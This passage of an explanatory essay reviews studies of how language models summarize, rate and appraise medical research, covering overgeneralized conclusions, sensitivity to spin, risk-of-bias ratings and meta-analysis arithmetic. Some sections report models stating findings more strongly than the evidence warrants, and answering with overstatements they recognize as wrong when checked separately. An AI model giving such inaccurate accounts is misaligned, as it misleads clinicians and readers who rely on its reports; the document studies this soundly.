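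That is a demanding human baseline, because Journal Watch authors are specialists writing for other specialists. A university press office might do much worse. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* (2026), a study of cancer research, found a lower rate of unsupported content in scientific summaries by LLMs (9.6%) than in plain-language summaries by human experts (40.6%). But the two sets came from different datasets, and people who write for patients add background explanations, which an automatic check against the source will count as unsupported.

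When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models in one prompt not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion nearly doubled (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek's generalized summaries rose from 46 to 87. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with a drop from 31 to 24. The researchers compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they acknowledge that this explanation is untested. The prompt may instead have led to longer summaries, which would have raised the count because a single broad claim was enough to classify a text as "generalized".

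### Do weak findings gain more than strong ones?

Peters and Chin-Yee did not sort the studies they used by strength. All the originals came from top journals, and the 100 full articles were all prospective clinical studies, so the sample probably contained few very weak findings. The study is therefore good evidence that AI summaries inflate findings, but it can't directly show whether they flatten the distinction between strong and weak ones.

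Its published counts do let us calculate whether a difference in the wording of the originals survived in the summaries. ChatGPT-4o turned 48 of the 80 restricted medical abstracts (60%) into generalized summaries. Of the 20 abstracts that were already generalized, 17 (85%) stayed that way. The difference of 25 percentage points, or 0.25, is the slope from the first section calculated with two levels of strength instead of four, so 1 again means faithful summaries and 0 means the difference is lost.

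| Model and request | Restricted originals that became generalized | Generalized originals that stayed generalized | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B, plain request | 89% | 90% | 0.01 |
| ChatGPT-4o, plain request | 60% | 85% | 0.25 |
| ChatGPT-4.5, plain request | 33% | 75% | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek, plain request | 36% | 85% | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, plain request | 28% | 90% | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain request | 18% | 85% | 0.68 |
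| DeepSeek, asked for accuracy | 84% | 100% | 0.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked for accuracy | 10% | 80% | 0.70 |

These slopes are rough because only 20 of the original abstracts had generalized conclusions, so a single abstract moves the third column by five points. Still, the difference between the models is large. A reader could have learned almost nothing from LLaMA's summaries about how broadly the original authors stated their conclusions, but a fair amount from Claude's.

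The gap between the two groups of journals also narrowed, from 68 points to 41. Of the 100 abstracts from science journals, 88 were already generalized, which left little room for an increase, and 91 of GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of them were generalized. For the medical journals, the number rose from 20 in the abstracts to 50 in the summaries.

Restricted wording is a poor indicator of weak evidence, though. Leading medical journals prefer the past tense for all trials, so an excellent trial may have a more cautious conclusion than a weak psychology experiment. The models dropped the authors' caution, which only loosely reflects the certainty of the evidence.

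One experiment, reported in *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), varied the strength of the evidence by changing the sample size. LLMs read about a fictitious study of loss aversion, the human tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and then made choices of their own. Reading about it shifted their choices towards loss aversion by about the same amount whether the study had more than 10,000 participants or fewer than 50. This looks like flattening, but the models may have been imitating the people described rather than weighing evidence about them, in which case the sample size would not matter.

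Some evidence points the other way. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (2026), a small exploratory study, found that ChatGPT's notes on articles had about as many errors as human researchers' notes and more often included an assessment of the study's quality. A summary that mentions a sample of 48 lets readers discount the finding, even if the verb is in the wrong tense.

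On balance, most models seem to make cautious claims of every kind broader, which narrows the gap between cautious and broad claims because the broad ones can't get much broader. Researchers could run a cheap, direct test by writing pairs of abstracts that differ only in sample size, blinding or the presence of a control group, and comparing the models' summaries.

### How readers take a general claim

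In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that Peters and Chin-Yee found models loosening the wording of abstracts, which is different from exaggerating the evidence. The strength of this objection depends on how readers interpret the looser wording.

*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested that with 192 laypeople, 240 people with advanced degrees (mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers) and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, which each answered 50 times. The people and models rated 18 real research conclusions on five-point scales. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense ("reduced") or with a hedge ("might reduce" or "the study suggests").

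Across all groups, readers rated past-tense conclusions as applying to fewer people than generics, by 0.36 points, and as very slightly more credible, by 0.05 points. They rated hedged conclusions as less credible than generics, by 0.14 points. Grawitch is therefore partly right. Changing the past tense to a generic makes readers apply a finding more widely, but it doesn't make them surer of it. Dropping a hedge makes them slightly surer.

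Ratings differed more between groups than between wordings. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated generics as applying less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them as applying more widely, by 0.25 and 0.53 points, and ChatGPT-5 also rated them a full point more credible than laypeople did. An expert may write "statins reduce the risk" with certain patients in mind, while a lay reader takes it to be about people in general.

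The models also responded differently to tense. When a conclusion was in the past tense, psychologists lowered their ratings of its breadth by 0.49 points more than laypeople did. The two models' ratings moved the other way relative to laypeople's, by 0.20 and 0.28 points. If the past tense has little effect on how a model interprets a claim, it isn't surprising that the model's summaries often drop the past tense.

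At the end of their survey, Peters and colleagues asked how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect of a treatment. Among the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the version without "suggests" 52% of the time, in one answer on the grounds that hedging can dilute the message for non-experts. DeepSeek mostly chose the "suggests" version, as people did. Survey answers are only indirect evidence of how a model writes summaries, and 50 runs of the same chatbot are not independent opinions.

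### Tests on newer models

No published study seems to have repeated Peters and Chin-Yee's design on models released in 2026. The closest, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), measured certainty instead of breadth. Five models rewrote 397 one-sentence scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. Human raters agreed only weakly with one another on this, and GPT-5.4-mini matched their average better than a typical single rater did.

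When asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, GPT-5.4-nano changed the stated certainty in 38% of cases, Claude 4.5 Haiku in 48%, and a small Gemini 3.1 model in 60%. Haiku did no better than the other models overall, unlike the larger Claude models in the earlier study. When asked to rewrite findings in the style of a newspaper, Claude and Gemini each changed the certainty in about 75% of cases, using phrases like "scientists have discovered". Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies of human journalism, which found that about 30% of findings are stated more strongly by the time they reach the media.

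Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it, so for those models a third to two-fifths of the changes were decreases. Some of these decreases are probably noise in the judging, but if the rest are real, the models probably misrank some claims as well as inflating their certainty.

These were mostly small, cheap models. The strongest models can err in the opposite direction. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers that predate ChatGPT. When asked for paragraphs that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra softened 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%, often by adding that the results did not establish the conclusion. Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none.

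Two doctoral students checked GPT-6-astra's changes against the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, as a good summary of a weak finding should. Most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information, and adding them to strong and weak claims alike makes the difference between those claims look smaller. Liao and colleagues studied rewriting, and models may respond differently when asked for a summary. The extra qualifications disappeared when the models were asked only to polish the text, and most people who want a summary don't ask for a critique.

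### Spin

All these tests compare summaries with the original text, but authors exaggerate too. Spin is wording that makes a trial's result look more favourable than the data show. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) found spin in 25 of 71 trials. The most common form was optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging", followed by emphasizing secondary outcomes that had gone better than the main one. A model that faithfully summarizes an abstract containing spin gets a perfect score for fidelity but still misleads the reader.

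In *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025), Yun, Zhang and colleagues tested 22 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, on 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts came from a randomized trial that Isabelle Boutron's team published in 2014. Her team had collected abstracts that put a favorable spin on cancer trials in which the treatment failed to achieve its main aim, and had rewritten each one without the spin.

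One pair of abstracts concerned 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The risk of the disease getting worse was about the same on both treatments (hazard ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.14). The original abstract's conclusion was that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the alternative, with the results slightly in its favour. The rewritten abstract's conclusion was that A was not more effective.

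Boutron's team randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read an abstract with or without spin and rate, from 0 to 10, how beneficial the treatment would be. Spin raised the rating by 0.71 points (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). When Yun and colleagues asked 22 models the same question, spin raised the rating by 3.38 points on average, and the increase was larger for every model than for the clinicians. The clinicians also rated the trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous, so some of them may have suspected that something was wrong.

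Besides changing the tone, the neutral version of the breast cancer abstract reported deaths, which were about equally common in both groups, and another outcome that didn't differ. Those extra facts partly justify a lower rating. But the clinicians read them too, so the extra facts can't explain why the models reacted nearly five times as strongly. The models may have used more of the rating scale than the clinicians did.

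The effect was smaller outside cancer research. Yun and colleagues had GPT-4o write neutral versions of 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The average difference was 1.99 points, this time with no clinicians for comparison.

Spin also carried over into summaries for the public. Yun and colleagues asked the models to explain each cancer abstract in language a ten-year-old could understand, then had three models rate the treatment from the simplified text alone. The models rated treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the summary came from a spun abstract than when it came from a neutral one. No lay readers took part, and it is unclear whether the models amplified the spin or only passed it on.

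Spin bears more directly on flattening than a change of tense does, because it isn't spread evenly. There is little reason to spin a trial that shows a clear benefit. Yun and colleagues cite a systematic review that found more spin in trials with non-significant main results and in studies at higher risk of bias. A reader who is easily swayed by spin will therefore overrate the weakest findings the most, which narrows the gap between them and the strong ones.

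### Recognizing spin

When Yun and colleagues asked 22 models whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time and GPT-4o Mini 85%. Yet even for the models that recognized spin more than 80% of the time, it influenced treatment ratings more than it did for the clinicians.

In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Windisch (2026) used this weakness to detect misleading conclusions. The study covered 250 randomized cancer trials, of which 146 had met their main goal and 104 had not. Three OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier judged whether each trial had succeeded, first from the abstract's conclusion alone and later from the whole abstract. If a model mistakes a failed trial for a success based on the conclusion but judges it correctly from the whole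 abstract, the conclusion is probably misleading.

The best of the models, o1, flagged ten trials in this way. Six of their conclusions left out the main outcome, one stressed a benefit in a subgroup, and one did not distinguish the main outcome from secondary ones. The other two were false alarms, in which the conclusion correctly named the better treatment but o1 had not identified it as the control. Among ten failed trials that o1 had classified correctly, only one left out the overall result for the main outcome. Windisch had no independent list of spun abstracts, so could not measure how much spin the method misses.

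Some spin can't be seen in the conclusion because the authors replaced the outcome they had planned to report. In *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026) had small open models compare planned outcomes with reported ones. The models had to work out, for instance, that "glycaemic control" covers a planned blood sugar test but that "pain" does not cover "pain severity and knee range of motion". Three models voting together were right 90% of the time. Their F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, was 0.78, compared with 0.87 to 0.90 for older language models trained specially for the task.

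### Prompts that reduce inflation and spin

General requests for care have inconsistent effects. The accuracy prompt that backfired in 2025 is roughly comparable to one that Liao and colleagues tested. Their request for a scientifically accurate paragraph made GPT-6-astra retract claims about as often as a request to satisfy reviewers did. The two accuracy prompts had opposite effects, so the result of such a request seems to depend on the model and the task. Belem and colleagues found that prompts could reduce changes in certainty but did not eliminate them.

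Advice about temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, is also unsettled. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7, and they recommend the low setting. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most likely next word, as a model does at temperature 0, made the changes in certainty worse, mostly by raising it. The two studies may both be right, because they used different models and the first measured how broad the conclusions were, while the second measured how certain they sounded.

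Specific instructions work better. When Yun and colleagues told the models whether each cancer abstract contained spin, the average effect of spin on the benefit rating fell from 3.38 points to 1.94. It fell only to 2.59 when the models used their own labels. The best method was a single prompt that asked the model first to decide whether there was spin and then to rate the treatment. This reduced the effect to 1.14, not far from the clinicians' 0.71. On the abstracts from other specialties, the combined prompt helped less, and the models' own labels didn't help at all.

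Every trial in the cancer test had failed to achieve its main aim, so lower ratings were always an improvement. Nobody knows whether the same prompt would also lower the ratings of honest reports of treatments that work. If it did, it would reduce inflated ratings but also narrow the gap between strong and weak findings. A test that included some successful trials could show whether this happens.

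Newer models still overstate research findings, even though they can often recognize the overstatements. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) found that frontier models overstate what related papers establish when people ask whether a research question is still open. The models recognized most of these overstatements when they checked the papers' full texts separately. GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of 40 new questions to be unstudied but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. Across 22 models, this gap between judgement and answer was larger in the more capable ones. When Zyskind assembled the answer from the model's own judgement and a separate check of each cited paper, the share of plain statements rose to 95%. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found that research agents that draw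 on many sources also make stronger claims than those sources warrant.

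## How AI judges the quality of a study

A faithful summary repeats a trial's reported findings and caveats, but it doesn't assess whether the trial's methods justify those findings. Systematic reviewers have to make that judgment for every trial they include. For randomized trials, they mostly use one of two Cochrane tools, RoB 1 (2011) or its replacement, RoB 2 (2019). Many still prefer RoB 1, partly because RoB 2 can take half an hour or more for a single outcome.

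### From questions to a rating

RoB 2 covers five domains, each a different way for bias to get into a trial:

1. The randomization process. People who enrol patients may be able to foresee the next assignment and steer patients accordingly.
2. Deviations from the intended treatments. Patients or doctors who know the assignment may change the care.
3. Missing outcome data. The people who drop out may be the ones doing badly.
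4. Measurement of the outcome. Someone who knows who got the treatment may score it generously.
5. Selection of the reported result. Researchers may measure an outcome in several ways and publish the most flattering one.

A rater answers up to 22 "signalling questions" with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". Some questions apply only if earlier ones received certain answers. A flow chart for each domain then converts the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk. The overall rating is normally that of the worst domain, though "some concerns" in several domains can also lead to an overall rating of high risk.

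In the invented footbath trial, 48 people reported how quickly they fell asleep. In the fourth domain, the rater notes that the participants measured the outcome themselves and knew who had taken footbaths, which could have influenced their reports. The last question is whether it probably did. If the rater answers "probably yes", both the domain and the whole trial are at high risk, but "probably no" leads only to "some concerns". In the first domain, if the paper doesn't explain how the researchers concealed the assignments, the rater answers "no information", and the domain gets "some concerns" even if the researchers did everything properly.

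Two careful raters can therefore differ by a whole level over one "probably", and a badly written paper counts against a well-run trial.

### Cohen's kappa

Most studies of AI raters report Cohen's kappa, which is calculated like this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each call 70% of trials low risk, and they agree on 65% of trials. If they had rated trials at random in those proportions, both would say "low" for 49% of trials (0.7 × 0.7) and "not low" for 9% (0.3 × 0.3). Chance agreement is therefore 58%, and kappa is (0.65 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.17.

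When two raters use two categories in the same proportions, as here, kappa equals the slope from the first section. The second rater calls a trial low risk 75% of the time when the first rater does, and 58% of the time when the first rater doesn't. The difference is 0.17, so only about a sixth of the distinction one rater draws shows up in the other's ratings.

Kappa also depends on how common each category is. If both raters called 90% of trials low risk and agreed on 85%, kappa would again be 0.17. The same results can therefore look terrible on kappa and excellent on another measure. *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 128 observational studies of industrial chemicals called PFAS. The model matched the human ratings 64.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.20. It scored 0.88 on Gwet's AC2, a measure less sensitive to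 a dominant category. The more useful comparison is probably with the human raters, who had matched the same reference ratings about 90% of the time.

### How much people disagree

Human raters are a poor standard for this task because they often disagree with each other. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026), a letter, cites a 2020 test in which experienced reviewers used RoB 2. Agreement between the reviewers had a kappa of only 0.16 on the overall rating and ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 on single domains.

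RoB 1 has had similar problems. *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (2014) compared the two groups' ratings of 108 physical therapy trials and found an overall kappa of 0.02. Cochrane's reviewers rated 66 of the trials as high risk, while the external reviewers rated 31 as high risk. Most of the disagreement was over whether a trial was at "high" or "unclear" risk. *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials* (2024) also found large disagreement between Cochrane reviews on hypertension that rated the same trials.

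Some of these differences are mistakes. *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews* (2019) found that judgements about randomization often didn't follow Cochrane's own handbook, although reviewers may have had information that they didn't write down. Other differences are matters of policy. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cochrane team that credited a trial with concealing its assignments because an experienced research network had run it, though the trial's paper didn't mention concealment. Other teams treated symptom scores as blinded because the staff collecting them were blinded, even though the patients reporting the symptoms were not.

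*Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (2022) points out that disagreement between raters could lead two groups to make different recommendations from the same trials. It adds that intensive, standardized training may make raters much more consistent.

### Stricter than the reviewers

In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) had four models assess 200 trials in the spring of 2025. They compared the models' ratings with RoB 1 ratings from Cochrane reviews for half of the trials and with RoB 2 ratings from meta-analyses in leading medical journals for the other half.

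| Model | Kappa with people, RoB 1 | Kappa with people, RoB 2 | Kappa with itself on a second run, RoB 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

None of the four models did clearly better than chance on RoB 2, but Nyrhi and colleagues note that trained people typically reach only 0.15 to 0.20. The last column, which shows how consistently each model repeats its ratings, may be more worrying, because a model that often changes its rating can't agree closely with anyone.

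Three of the models gave most trials at least "some concerns". By contrast, Gemini Flash 2.0 identified only 5% of the trials that people had rated as high risk and fewer than half of those with any concerns. Both patterns erase differences between trials, because a label given to nearly every trial conveys little about any one of them.

In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT-o3's RoB 2 ratings of 50 trials with those of the original reviewers and of a panel that hadn't seen the reviewers' ratings. The model rated 34% of the trials as having a high risk of bias, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the original reviewers. Gandhi and colleagues suspect that the original reviewers were lenient because low-risk trials make a review's conclusions look stronger.

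Readers could allow for a model that was always one notch stricter than people, but the published ratings of the 50 trials show that o3's strictness was less orderly than that:

| Panel's rating | o3: low risk | o3: some concerns | o3: high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (15 trials) | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Some concerns (24 trials) | 3 | 11 | 10 |
| High risk (11 trials) | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The model separated the panel's low-risk trials from the rest to some extent. But it rated nearly the same share of trials "high risk" whether the panel had some concerns about them (42%) or considered them high risk (45%). With the three levels scored as 0, 1 and 2, regressing the model's ratings on the panel's gives a slope of 0.33. The slope for the original reviewers is 0.48, so they preserved more of the panel's distinctions even though they were much more lenient.

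*Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination* (2026) found a similar pattern in three models. When the RoB 2 ratings were reduced to two categories, the models agreed with people 93% to 98% of the time on randomization and on selective reporting, but they matched the exact rating much less often.

The instructions may partly explain why models are stricter here, even though they usually make findings sound stronger in summaries. Gandhi and colleagues told o3 to judge only what the article reported, while the panel also looked up trial registries, so o3 may have penalized gaps that the panel could fill. Nyrhi and colleagues found that their models failed to retrieve public protocols even after identifying the registration numbers. But missing protocols account for little of the disagreement. When the team replaced the models' ratings of selective reporting with the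 human ratings for trials without a protocol, overall kappa was still only 0.05 for o3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek.

With different instructions, a model can also be too lenient. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, gave GPT-4o only the methods sections of 75 trials and asked for RoB 1 ratings. People had rated 53 of the trials as high risk, but the model rated only 30 that way and called 12 of the 53 low risk. Readers usually can't tell from a methods section how many patients dropped out or which results the authors left out. Agreement between the model and the human ratings was 50.7%, against 37.1% expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.22. On randomization alone, which methods sections describe, kappa was 0.54.

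### What agreement with people can prove

If people reach a kappa of only 0.16 with one another, a low score for a model may reflect bad human ratings as much as bad AI ratings. Suppose, as a simplification, that each trial has a correct rating, that half of all trials are at high risk and half at low risk, and that each person is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Two people will then agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials, which gives a kappa of 0.16, the same as in the 2020 test. A perfect model would agree with either person on 70% of trials, which gives a kappa of 0.40.

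On these assumptions, even a flawless rater would score only 0.40. The models in the RoB 2 test, which scored 0.06 to 0.13, would be right about 58% to 66% of the time, somewhat less often than a person. The real ceiling is probably higher than 0.40, because published ratings usually come from two or more people who have discussed their disagreements. People also share habits, so their errors aren't independent, and there probably isn't one correct rating for every trial.

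So neither a low kappa nor one that matches the human kappa shows whether a model is good. Two raters who both guess most of the time will agree with each other about as poorly as with anyone else. A high kappa would be better evidence that the model is good, but only if the model hadn't seen the published ratings during training.

The panel in Gandhi and colleagues' study is a more useful benchmark. Its members used a common method and agreed with one another fairly well, with a kappa of 0.56. Agreement between the panel and o3 was much lower, at 0.23. Both kappas give partial credit for near misses.

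Researchers could also test a model without human ratings, though none of these studies did. Rose and colleagues note that trials with inadequate randomization tend to report exaggerated effects. If the trials that a model rates as high risk show larger benefits than other trials of the same treatment, the model has detected a real difference, whether or not reviewers agree with its ratings.

### Ratings that contradict the answers

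Because RoB 2 has explicit rules, researchers can check whether a model's ratings follow from its own answers without deciding who is right about the trial. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on ten models with 626 assessments of 201 trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent. It correctly identified which follow-up questions applied 99% of the time, and 88% of its domain ratings matched those implied by the rules. Its overall rating almost always followed from its domain ratings, but only 45% of its assessments were consistent from beginning to end.

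That number looks worse than it is because a single error anywhere makes the whole assessment count as wrong. With five domains and an 88% chance of getting each one right, only about 53% of assessments would have no errors in the domain ratings. Other models did much worse, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 30%, GPT 5.1 at 24% and Llama 3.3 70B at 0%. The second domain, deviations from the intended treatments, was the hardest to rate. The human raters in the 2020 test also had their lowest kappa, 0.04, in that domain.

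The obvious remedy is to ask the model only for the answers and let an ordinary program apply the rules. This raised the share of Llama 4 Maverick's domain ratings that matched the experts' from 46% to 67%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose only from 68% to 71%, and GPT 5.1's barely changed, at about 55%. The better models' remaining disagreements with the experts come mostly from errors in the models' answers or in the experts' ratings.

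Huang, Lai and colleagues had tried the same remedy on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model gave the same answer as three trained reviewers on 83% of the signalling questions. For 20 of the 40 trials, applying the rules raised its agreement with the reviewers' overall ratings from 70% to 90%. But the reviewers had rated all 20 of those trials as high risk, so a program that always printed "high risk" would have scored 100%. The model's wrong answers are more informative. It quoted a statement that a psychologist had made the randomization list with Excel's random number function, then answered that the paper gave no information about the method. It also miscounted how many people had entered and finished trials, which caused errors in later answers about missing data.

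The AI took 1.9 minutes per trial, compared with 31.5 for a person, but a reviewer will need some of the time saved to catch errors like these.

### Adding human checks and trial documents

Attaching the evidence to each judgement is one way to make checking faster. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from 2024, on 4,321 RoB 1 judgements from published reviews. A clinician picks the relevant passage of a trial report, and the trained model, TRoB-1, proposes a rating and quotes the sentence that supports it. The clinician then accepts or corrects the rating.

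On 161 judgements about 24 new trials, TRoB-1 was right 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 52% to 60% for the untrained model. (Each range covers the results from passages chosen by two different clinicians.) However, always answering "low risk" would have been right 68% of the time. The human check raised accuracy to 82% for one clinician and 84.5% for the other, and it didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. After the check, neither clinician rated any high-risk item as low risk.

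Both clinicians left some "unclear" items at low risk, which Li and colleagues acknowledge can make evidence look better than it is. Each clinician took about 8 hours, while the two experts who set the correct ratings had needed 16 and 18. Nobody tested the clinicians without the AI, so it isn't certain how much of the accuracy or the time saved came from TRoB-1. The two experts, who had settled their criteria in advance and worked without AI, agreed on 149 of the 161 judgements before any discussion, which is far better than human raters usually do.

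TRoB-1 leaves people to judge selective reporting, since a trial report can't show what its authors planned and then dropped. The Kurate system (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) collects a trial's registration and protocol along with the published paper, so it can compare the planned outcomes with the reported ones. It links each judgement to a passage and scores eight aspects of quality, including statistical power, selective reporting and funding. It then combines the scores into a grade from A to F and decides separately whether to use the paper as evidence.

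Kurate gave SPRINT, an influential trial of blood pressure targets, an overall grade of A. The trial got full marks on selective reporting because its main outcome matched the one registered before it began. It got only 0.67 out of 1 on causal identification because the paper wasn't fully explicit about blinding or how the researchers concealed the assignments. A reader who disagrees can see which judgement to dispute, which isn't possible with a bare rating of "some concerns".

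Vowels and Cummins applied Kurate to 4,347 papers, mostly randomized trials:

| Grade | Papers | Share excluded as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 280 | 26% |
| B | 934 | 40% |
| C | 1,425 | 54% |
| D | 1,471 | 61% |
| E | 236 | 72% |
| F | 1 | 0% |

Kurate gives papers different ratings, but we don't know whether those differences are right, because nobody has compared its scores, grades or exclusions with expert judgements. Vowels and Cummins tested only its extraction of facts, which matched expert labels 91% of the time for protocols and 79% for published results. The grades may also partly measure paperwork such as trial registration, which older trials often lack. Only 4% of papers from before 2000 got a C or better, compared with 71% of those from 2020 onwards.

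### Studies other than trials

*Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* (Aldalou, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about flattening outside randomized trials. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1,423 papers with MERSQI, which gives up to 18 points for criteria such as design, sampling and data analysis. People, nearly always in pairs, had already scored every paper.

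The average human score was 11.8, compared with 11.7 for GPT-5, 12.3 for Claude and 12.7 for Gemini. Claude's extra half point was spread evenly over good and bad papers, so it raised the scores without bringing them closer together. Gemini's extra points went mainly to the papers that people had scored lowest, which moved the weak studies closer to the strong ones. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.75, compared with 2.00 for the human scores. Only Gemini both raised and compressed the scores. All three models rated the validity of studies' measurements much higher than people did.

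A reviewer deciding which studies to trust most needs an accurate ranking more than accurate scores. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026) compared language models' rankings of studies with experts' rankings. Five models, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, scored 107 studies on three topics using a yes-or-no checklist. The checklist is designed for studies that group people by how they change over time, such as how they recover from trauma. The correlation between the models' and the experts' rankings ranged from 0.36 to 0.72, depending on the model and the topic.

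Many errors came from the wording of the checklist. One item was whether a paper reported group sizes for all the statistical models its authors had tried. The LLMs often answered yes if they found the sizes for one or two, while the experts answered no, so a paper that reported only some of the sizes got the same credit as one that reported them all. After Van der Kuil and colleagues split or removed such items, every LLM's kappa with the experts went up on the trauma studies.

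Agreeing with people on more of the individual questions did not always make a model better at ranking studies by quality. GPT-5 mini's kappa on the trauma studies rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but its rank correlation with the experts fell from 0.63 to 0.41. There were only 38 of these studies, and the experts had originally scored them with the old checklist, so the drop may not mean much.

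## How AI combines studies that disagree

After judging each trial, a reviewer still has to combine them into one answer, and trials often disagree. The crudest method is vote counting, which means tallying the trials for and against a treatment and siding with the majority. A meta-analysis instead gives more weight to the more precise trials. An LLM that summarizes ten abstracts in a paragraph may be using either method or neither, and readers can seldom tell which from the paragraph.

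### Counting and weighting

Suppose four trials test whether a drug prevents heart attacks. Three small trials each find a risk ratio of 0.61, a 39% reduction in risk. One large trial finds a risk ratio of 1.00, which means no effect. Counting the trials favours the drug 3 to 1, and each small trial just reaches statistical significance on its own (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.99).

To pool the trials, statisticians first take the natural logarithm of each risk ratio, so that "no effect" becomes 0 and halving a risk is as far from 0 as doubling it. On this scale each small trial finds −0.5 with a standard error of 0.25, and the large trial finds 0 with a standard error of 0.05. (The standard error is the typical size of the error that chance alone would cause.) The inverse-variance formula then weights each trial by its precision:

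weight = 1 ÷ (standard error)²

pooled effect = Σ(weight × effect) ÷ Σ(weight)

standard error of the pooled effect = 1 ÷ √Σ(weight)

Each small trial gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.25² = 16, and the large trial gets 1 ÷ 0.05² = 400. The weights add up to 448, so the pooled effect is 3 × 16 × (−0.5) ÷ 448 = −0.054, with a standard error of 0.047. This converts to a risk ratio of 0.95, with a confidence interval of 0.86 to 1.04. The estimated reduction is now 5%, down from 39% in the small trials, and the confidence interval includes no effect.

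This calculation is called fixed-effect pooling. It assumes that all four trials measure one true effect and differ only by chance. That is hard to believe here, because chance would produce disagreement this large only about once in 75 times. Random-effects pooling assumes that the true effect varies from trial to trial. It estimates the variance of the true effect and adds it to each trial's own variance before calculating the weights. Here the added variance is about 0.087, which is somewhat more than a small trial's own variance (0.25² = 0.0625) but about 35 times the large trial's (0.05² = 0.0025). The weights become 6.7 for each small trial and 11.2 for the large trial.

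| Method | Weight of the three small trials together | Weight of the large trial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 75% | 25% | 3 to 1 for the drug |
| Random-effects pooling | 64% | 36% | Risk ratio 0.73 (0.51 to 1.03) |
| Fixed-effect pooling | 11% | 89% | Risk ratio 0.95 (0.86 to 1.04) |

The more the trials disagree, the closer random-effects pooling comes to weighting them all equally. A doctor would care whether the drug prevents 27% of heart attacks or 5%, but further arithmetic on these four results can't show which figure is right.

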